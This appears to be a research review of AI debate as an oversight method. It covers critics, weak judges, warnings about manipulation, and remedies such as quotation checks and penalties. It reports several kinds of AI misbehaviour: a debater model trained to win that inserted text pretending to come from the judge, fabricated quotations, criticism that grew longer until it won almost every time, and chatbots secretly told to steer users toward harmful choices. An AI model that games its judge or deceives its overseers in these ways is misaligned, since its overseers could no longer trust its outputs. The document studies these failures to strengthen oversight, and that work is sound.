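A judge may be too suspicious because a critic has given it bad reasons to be. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites work by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) in which AI critics helped people find flaws in summaries and code but could also invent problems. A critic that reports every suspicion will catch more real faults but also report more false ones.

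*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested how a critic affects a weaker AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A critic running on the same model then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and the judge labelled it correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the proposer. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well they identify correct and incorrect solutions.

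The critic raised this score by 14 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings and made no reliable difference in the other two. Almost all the gain came from the critic's opening position. Rebuttals changed few verdicts, which matters here because debaters would often accuse each other in their rebuttals.

The table shows, in percentage points, how the critic's opening changed the share of solutions the judge accepted, compared with when the judge saw only the solution.

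| Critic | Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | +1.8 | −35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +12.3 | −20.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +33.3 | +8.5 |
| gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | +0.9 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | +3.4 | −0.6 |

None of the judges became less willing to accept correct solutions. Gemini 3 Flash and the larger Qwen judge rejected many more incorrect ones, which is the intended effect of a warning. Claude Opus 4.5, which had been too reluctant to accept correct solutions, became more willing to accept both kinds, especially correct ones.

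The critics themselves mostly erred by failing to object, not by inventing objections. But they could agree with the proposer, and both could win. In the usual form of debate, a debater has to oppose its rival's answer even when that answer is right, so it has much more reason to invent a fault.

How the judge treated the critic also mattered. In the three pairings that improved, judges nearly always checked the solution themselves before reaching a correct verdict. The gpt-oss judge did this in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. A false accusation would easily mislead such a judge, and a true one would help little unless the critic was better than the judge at spotting mistakes.

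Invented faults are hard to count because the answer key may be wrong. The same researchers reviewed BigCodeBench, a popular benchmark of 1,140 programming tasks, and found at least one problem with 57% of them. One task asked for all the dates in a range, including the first and last. For 1 to 10 January that means ten dates, but the official test required nine. Both debaters wrote code that produced ten, and the judge accepted it, but it failed the test. A critic that called this code faulty would have been counted as correct.

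### Judges that invent faults

In some of the programming debates, the proposer and the critic both correctly said that a solution worked, but the judge rejected it anyway. It had often made up its own counterexample and got the arithmetic wrong. The researchers suspected that the judge's instructions were the cause. These told it to treat the proposer's defence of its solution as biased, which is close to a general warning about a speaker. They also told the judge to work through an example, to demand a concrete failing case before rejecting a solution, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt.

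When the researchers removed all four instructions, the Qwen3.5 35B judge's score rose by about 8 percentage points if it heard only from the proposer, and hardly changed if it also heard from a critic. The gpt-oss judge's scores fell by 2 to 7 points, partly because more of its verdicts were in a format the researchers' program couldn't read.

This doesn't settle whether telling a judge to distrust a debater does harm. Two of the four instructions encouraged suspicion and the other two restrained it. The researchers also report only the combined score, not separate results for correct and incorrect solutions. The Qwen judge improved by about 8 points when it saw a solution with no defence, so the instruction to distrust the defence was probably not the main problem. A likelier cause is that the judge had to work through an example and got it wrong.

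## How could a warning of manipulation keep its value?

Warnings about manipulation can work when they are true and come from somebody with nothing to gain. The best evidence comes from two 2026 experiments in which researchers warned people about an AI system that was trying to change their beliefs. Neither experiment included an honest speaker or a second debater, so they don't show whether warnings would help a debate judge. Several ideas might make debaters' own warnings more informative, but hardly anyone has tested them on warnings.

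### Warnings about a single AI persuader

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with an AI model instructed to change their minds. In the first study, 1,992 people talked about housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people talked to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 topics, such as whether the country would have fewer problems if it put more emphasis on traditional family ties. Some participants first read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

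Warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. In the second study, some participants also learned which way the AI would argue, but this made no reliable difference (3.5 points less change on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.2 for the warning alone). Orchinik and Rand call this version specific, but it wasn't about any particular claim, so both versions are general warnings in the sense used here. A debate judge already knows which answer each debater is defending, so a debater would gain little by announcing it.

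The effect was small in absolute terms, about two points on the 100-point scale, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. But 48% may understate how much persuasion the warnings prevented. The AI nearly always argued against the participant's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one the second time even if nobody has argued with them, so no warning could prevent that part of the change.

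Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested warnings that appeared during the conversation. Their 488 participants asked an AI model for advice, for example about managing money, and the model had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky investments. About half of them used an interface called DISARM. After the AI's third reply, DISARM announced that the chatbot could be manipulative, and from then on it tagged each manipulative reply. Clicking a tag highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, and explained how it might work and what hidden aim it served.

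People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the AI's goal on a 100-point scale without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. The interface combined a general warning with specific ones that gave reasons, so the experiment can't show which kind of warning caused the reduction.

The two studies had different results on trust. In the experiments by Orchinik and Rand, trust in generative AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could be due to chance. In the DISARM experiment, trust fell in both groups, but the researchers measured it after telling everybody that the AI had manipulated them. One belief, that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind, weakened more among people who had seen the warnings, so the warnings may have added some general distrust.

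Other warnings have changed people's opinions of an AI system without protecting them from its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), detailed labels on an AI system that flattered its users changed how people saw it, but no label made them less susceptible to its advice. The researchers suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, which a label doesn't change. Eder et al. (*Annie, Are You Okay?*, 2026) studied personalised AI advice and concluded that recognising influence is different from resisting it. They cite an experiment in which people believed a label saying that AI had written a policy message, but the message still persuaded them. They also cite one in which warnings about a biased writing assistant didn't remove its effect on users' attitudes. A debate judge might likewise agree that a debater is manipulative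 and still choose its answer.

### Whether an honest speaker would suffer too

In both successful experiments, the AI was steering people in every conversation, so the warnings were always appropriate, and a participant who rejected everything the AI wrote would have looked well protected. To test whether warnings make people more discerning, researchers would need to give the same warning about an AI that sometimes gave accurate information without steering people. Orchinik and Rand leave this to future work. They argue that their warning was targeted to some extent because participants' trust in AI stayed stable, but that general trust doesn't show how much people would have believed this AI if it had been honest.

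Suppose a warning makes a judge discount a debate's arguments, sound and misleading alike, as much as these participants discounted the AI's. A rough calculation using the earlier model of partial distrust then puts the judge's weight on the arguments (λ) at about 0.52 after a warning like Orchinik and Rand's, and about 0.22 after one like DISARM's. The table gives the judge's final probability for the right answer when the arguments favour it by a ratio of 6.

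| Warning | Weight on the arguments (λ) | Prior of 20% | Prior of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% | 80% |
| Cuts persuasion by 48% | 0.52 | 39% | 63% |
| Cuts persuasion by 78% | 0.22 | 27% | 50% |

If a warning made people resist all arguments equally, then the better it protected them from a manipulative persuader, the more it would hurt an honest debater. The figures are only illustrative, because a change in attitude isn't the same quantity as a change in log odds. The real effect on an honest debater may be milder, since people may resist weak arguments more than strong ones.

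The participants also heard only one side, so they could resist it by keeping their original view, whereas a debate judge who resists one debater moves towards the other. The warnings came from researchers who gained nothing from being believed.

### Why instructions to be honest may not be enough

An experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training debaters to win would override the simplest way to protect the value of their warnings, which is to tell them to give only true ones. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model on difficult maths problems. One copy, Alice, solved a problem, another copy, Bob, criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

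In one version, Bob's instructions were to confirm correct solutions and object only to important flaws, and in another, they were to present the strongest evidence against Alice. Bob ended up behaving the same way in both. Early in training, it often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end it rarely did. It pointed out steps that Alice really had skipped, but also quibbled over ambiguous wording in the problems.

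Having an opponent still helped. Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, often by inserting text that pretended to come from the judge or from Bob. It did this in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. With Bob, Alice didn't use these tricks late in training. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% without an opponent, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for matching the known answers.

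Kenton and colleagues also tried a weaker judge, which couldn't reason privately and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. Bob made up quotations, falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question, and easily swayed the judge. When the rules let Alice reply, Alice used bold type, capital letters and accusatory language against Bob. This is the closest published case of training leading debaters to accuse each other. The judge didn't disregard the debate, and it recognised correct answers better when Alice could reply. But Alice's reply also contained mathematical arguments, which may explain the improvement. The observations about tone come from reading transcripts, not from a count.

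If instructions don't work, developers would have to change the rules or the rewards. In the model with two warning rates, the honest debater warns with probability h and the dishonest one with probability f, and a judge learns from warnings only if h and f differ. The table lists six possible remedies, but no experiment seems to have tested any of them on debaters who accuse each other.

| Remedy | Intended effect | Closest experiment |
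|---|---|---|
| Require a quotation and a checkable reason | Lower f | Automatic checks on quotations in general |
| Charge debaters for warnings that fail | Lower f | Different rewards for an AI critic |
| Limit the number of warnings | Less distraction and distrust | Word limits for an AI critic |
| Have an independent party warn the judge | Warnings that don't depend on h or f | Warnings about a single persuader |
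| Tell the judge how often warnings were false | A better estimate of h and f | None in a debate |
| Let the judge question debaters | Lower f | Judges' questions in general |

### Requiring a quotation and a reason

A rule could hide any warning that has no quotation and no checkable reason, or whose reason fails a check. In the earlier invented example, the honest debater's reasons passed the check 80% of the time and the dishonest debater's 20%. If both tried to warn in every debate, the rule would lower h to 80% and f to 20%, and a judge who used only the warnings would be right 80% of the time instead of 50%. If a weaker check let through 70% of the dishonest debater's warnings, the judge would be right only 55% of the time.

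A program can easily check whether a quotation appears in its source. *LitLLMs, LLMs for Literature Review* (2024) describes a system that ranks research papers using a debate-like method, in which a language model extracts sentences from each paper's abstract. Removing the check that these sentences were in the abstract made the rankings slightly but reliably worse. The test covered only 100 papers and did not involve accusations of manipulation.

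Checking what a quotation shows is much harder. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) notes that a genuine quotation can still be cherry-picked, and suggests that a debating opponent could expose this by quoting other passages. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic checker of AI-written citations agreed with human reviewers on only 46% of a sample. It couldn't tell nonexistent works from those missing from its databases, or judge whether a real work supported the claim. A checker that can't judge support would also let through many false accusations of quoting out of context.

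A strict rule could also suppress true warnings. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater can make a dishonest argument that its opponent can't refute efficiently. The opponent may be right that the argument is misleading but have no short reason to give, so the rule would lower h when the manipulation was hardest to expose. It would also lower h when a debater manipulated through framing or the selection of true facts.

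Even a good reason helps the judge only as much as the debater's own judgement allows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that in the three pairings where a critic helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. It recommends that before relying on a critic, developers test whether it recognises wrong answers better than the judge does alone, and whether the judge checks the critic's objections instead of repeating them.

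### Charging for warnings that fail

Developers could reduce a debater's reward when its warning fails a check. The average penalty per warning would have to exceed the dishonest debater's gain from a believed warning, which raises its chance of winning by 50 percentage points. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and the penalty for a failed warning is 1.5 points. If 40% of the dishonest debater's warnings fail, it loses 0.6 points per warning on average and gains 0.5, so it does better to stay silent. The honest debater, whose warnings fail 10% of the time, loses only 0.15 points on average and keeps warning. With a penalty of 1 point, the dishonest debater would lose 0.4 points on average and keep warning.

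The penalty can deter the dishonest debater without deterring the honest one only because their warnings fail at different rates. If the honest debater's warnings also failed 40% of the time, a penalty of 1.5 points would stop both from giving warnings. In Takáts's model, excessive fines for failing to report had the opposite effect, leading banks to report everything.

There is some evidence that such penalties would change behaviour. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to judge whether solutions to maths problems were right. One set of rewards gave 0.8 for spotting a wrong solution and 0.6 for approving a right one. A model maximising this reward would approve a solution only if it was at least 57% sure that the solution was right (0.8/1.4). Swapping the two rewards lowers that threshold to 43%.

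The trained model shifted as expected from these thresholds. When the reward for spotting errors was larger, it approved fewer of the right solutions, but a larger share of the solutions it approved were right. When the reward for approving right solutions was larger, the opposite happened. This looks like a change in the model's criterion, with no sign that it became better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. A penalty for failed warnings would probably work the same way, removing the true warnings a debater was unsure about along with the false ones.

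The researchers could set these rewards because they knew which solutions were right. In a real debate, somebody would have to decide whether a warning had failed, including in borderline cases. The study of fake citations had a rule for such cases: a real work with the wrong year counted as a genuine citation with an error, but a real title with another work's authors counted as a fabrication. Debaters would need to know in advance whether a warning of misquotation counts as true when the opponent only made a slip like a wrong year.

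### Limiting the number of warnings

Kenton and colleagues found they had to limit how many words Bob could use, though they did not restrict its accusations. In early experiments without a limit, Bob's criticisms grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over, prevented this. At 150 words, Bob was more aggressive and occasionally won too often, but Alice's accuracy stayed stable. The researchers think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

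They also regret that a short limit keeps the critic from explaining subtle errors. A word limit may favour the accuser, since "my opponent is manipulating you" takes five words and a good answer could take a hundred. A separate limit on warnings would avoid this problem.

Such a limit wouldn't make warnings more informative by itself. If each debater could warn in only three debates out of ten and used the full allowance, h and f would both be 30%. Both debaters would warn in 9% of debates, compared with 81% when each warns nine times out of ten, but a lone warning would still have a likelihood ratio of 1. Warnings would become informative only if honest debaters saved theirs for cases they could prove and dishonest debaters had no provable cases.

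Fewer warnings would leave more room for arguments and give the judge fewer reasons to distrust everybody. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version of their interface, and some thought repeated warnings could be a burden. The final version therefore had one compulsory notice, and users could choose whether to open the later explanations. The researchers didn't compare it with a version that interrupted more often.

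A limit on warnings would also change how a judge should interpret a debater's silence. A judge who knows that a debater has no warnings left shouldn't treat its silence as approval of the opponent's claims.

### Warnings from an independent party

A third party, either a person or another AI model, could warn the judge, as the researchers did in both persuasion experiments. Its warnings wouldn't depend on h or f, and the judge could pay less attention to the debaters' accusations.

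Manipulation is hard to spot. DISARM didn't have to spot it, because the AI wrote down which tactic it would use before each reply, and the interface displayed that plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier barely agreed with them, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11. An independent warner this unreliable would flag honest and manipulative debaters about equally often, and people would trust its warnings more than they should.

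An independent party could instead warn in general terms that either debater might be misleading. This would not require detecting manipulation, but the warning would apply equally to both sides, so it would not indicate which is right. It might also slightly lower belief in true claims, as some general warnings about news have done.

An outside critic may also fall behind the debaters. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues replaced Bob with a critic that didn't learn during training, and the results were no better than with no critic. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the model it criticises. But a critic rewarded for convincing the judge would have the same reason to exaggerate as a debater.

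*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes another way to find manipulation. Each debater would get transparency tools for examining what happens inside an AI model, and could win by showing the judge evidence of deception inside its opponent. The DISARM result suggests that such warnings could be effective if the tools worked, since DISARM's warnings also drew on information from the AI itself.

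Hubinger's proposal is still only a proposal, and he points out two problems with it. Debaters would need to practise on deceptive models to learn how to catch deception, and developers are trying not to create such models. A debater who has to defend the less likely answer must also make arguments it doesn't believe, so the tools would have to distinguish this expected insincerity from the dangerous kind.

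### Telling the judge how often warnings were false

A judge who knew how often past warnings had been false could weigh new ones correctly. This wouldn't change h or f directly, but it would correct a judge who hadn't noticed f rise and so trusted lone warnings too much.

Judges would need separate figures for how reliable lone and mutual warnings are. Suppose the honest debater warns of manipulation in 90% of debates (h) and the dishonest debater, independently, in 80% (f). Then 47% of all warnings come from debaters defending the wrong answer, and a judge told only this might ignore every warning. But a lone warning comes from the honest debater 69% of the time.

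Developers could get these figures from test debates with known answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used this method to count how often its critic objected to correct solutions. That critic was free to agree with the proposer, so its rate would probably underestimate the rate for debaters who must always oppose each other. Knowing the correct answer also wouldn't show whether the opponent had been manipulative.

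The figures could also go out of date quickly. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did later, so a rate from the early debates would have made its later objections look more reliable than they were. If a good record led judges to trust lone warnings, dishonest debaters would have more reason to give them, and the record would get worse.

A judge who knows how accurate a warning is may still use it badly. Participants in the lie-detector experiment by Loconte and colleagues knew that their detector was 89% accurate, but they did worse than the detector alone.

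### Letting the judge ask questions

In one of the human debates described earlier, a judge asked for evidence that a statement was a lie, got none, and chose the right answer. If judges did this regularly, false accusations would be more likely to backfire, which should lower f.

So far, letting judges ask questions hasn't made them more accurate overall. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could interact with the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found no significant effect of questions in preliminary tests with AI judges and left them out of its main experiment. Judges in both studies could ask about anything, so neither result shows whether questions about accusations in particular would help.

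Some questions may be more useful than others. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives a mathematical account of when an AI model's answers should count as evidence. They count only if the question has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers. In the paper's example, someone reviewing a conference schedule picks one of its requirements at random, such as a speaker's availability, and compares it with fixed records. Asking the model to explain the schedule could help the reviewer decide what to check next, but the explanation wouldn't be evidence that the schedule worked.

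The same approach could test an accusation. Suppose B accuses A of misquoting a report, and both sides agree that if B is right, at least one in five of A's quotations must be wrong. The judge picks 14 quotations at random and asks A to show where each appears. If A is guilty, it would pass each check at most 80% of the time, and all 14 at most about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). But if the judge wrongly rejects 2% of accurate quotations, an innocent A would pass all 14 only about 75% of the time.

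Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. More checks make it harder for a false claim to get through, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail, and a tired reviewer will make more mistakes. Several small checks can still be better than one large one if each is easy enough to do reliably. A bare charge such as "A is manipulating you" contains no separate claims to sample, so a judge would first have to ask B which statements it means.

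In simulations without human participants, one AI model questioned another. The questioner rejected most of the deliberately wrong answers in two stress tests. On ordinary questions, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

Hubinger's proposal also includes cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of its opponent while the judge watches. The earlier copy wouldn't know how the argument had developed since, so it couldn't adjust its answers. B could ask a copy of A from before the accusation where a figure came from. If the copy named the same atlas that A named after the accusation, the judge would have some reason to doubt that A had invented the source in reply.
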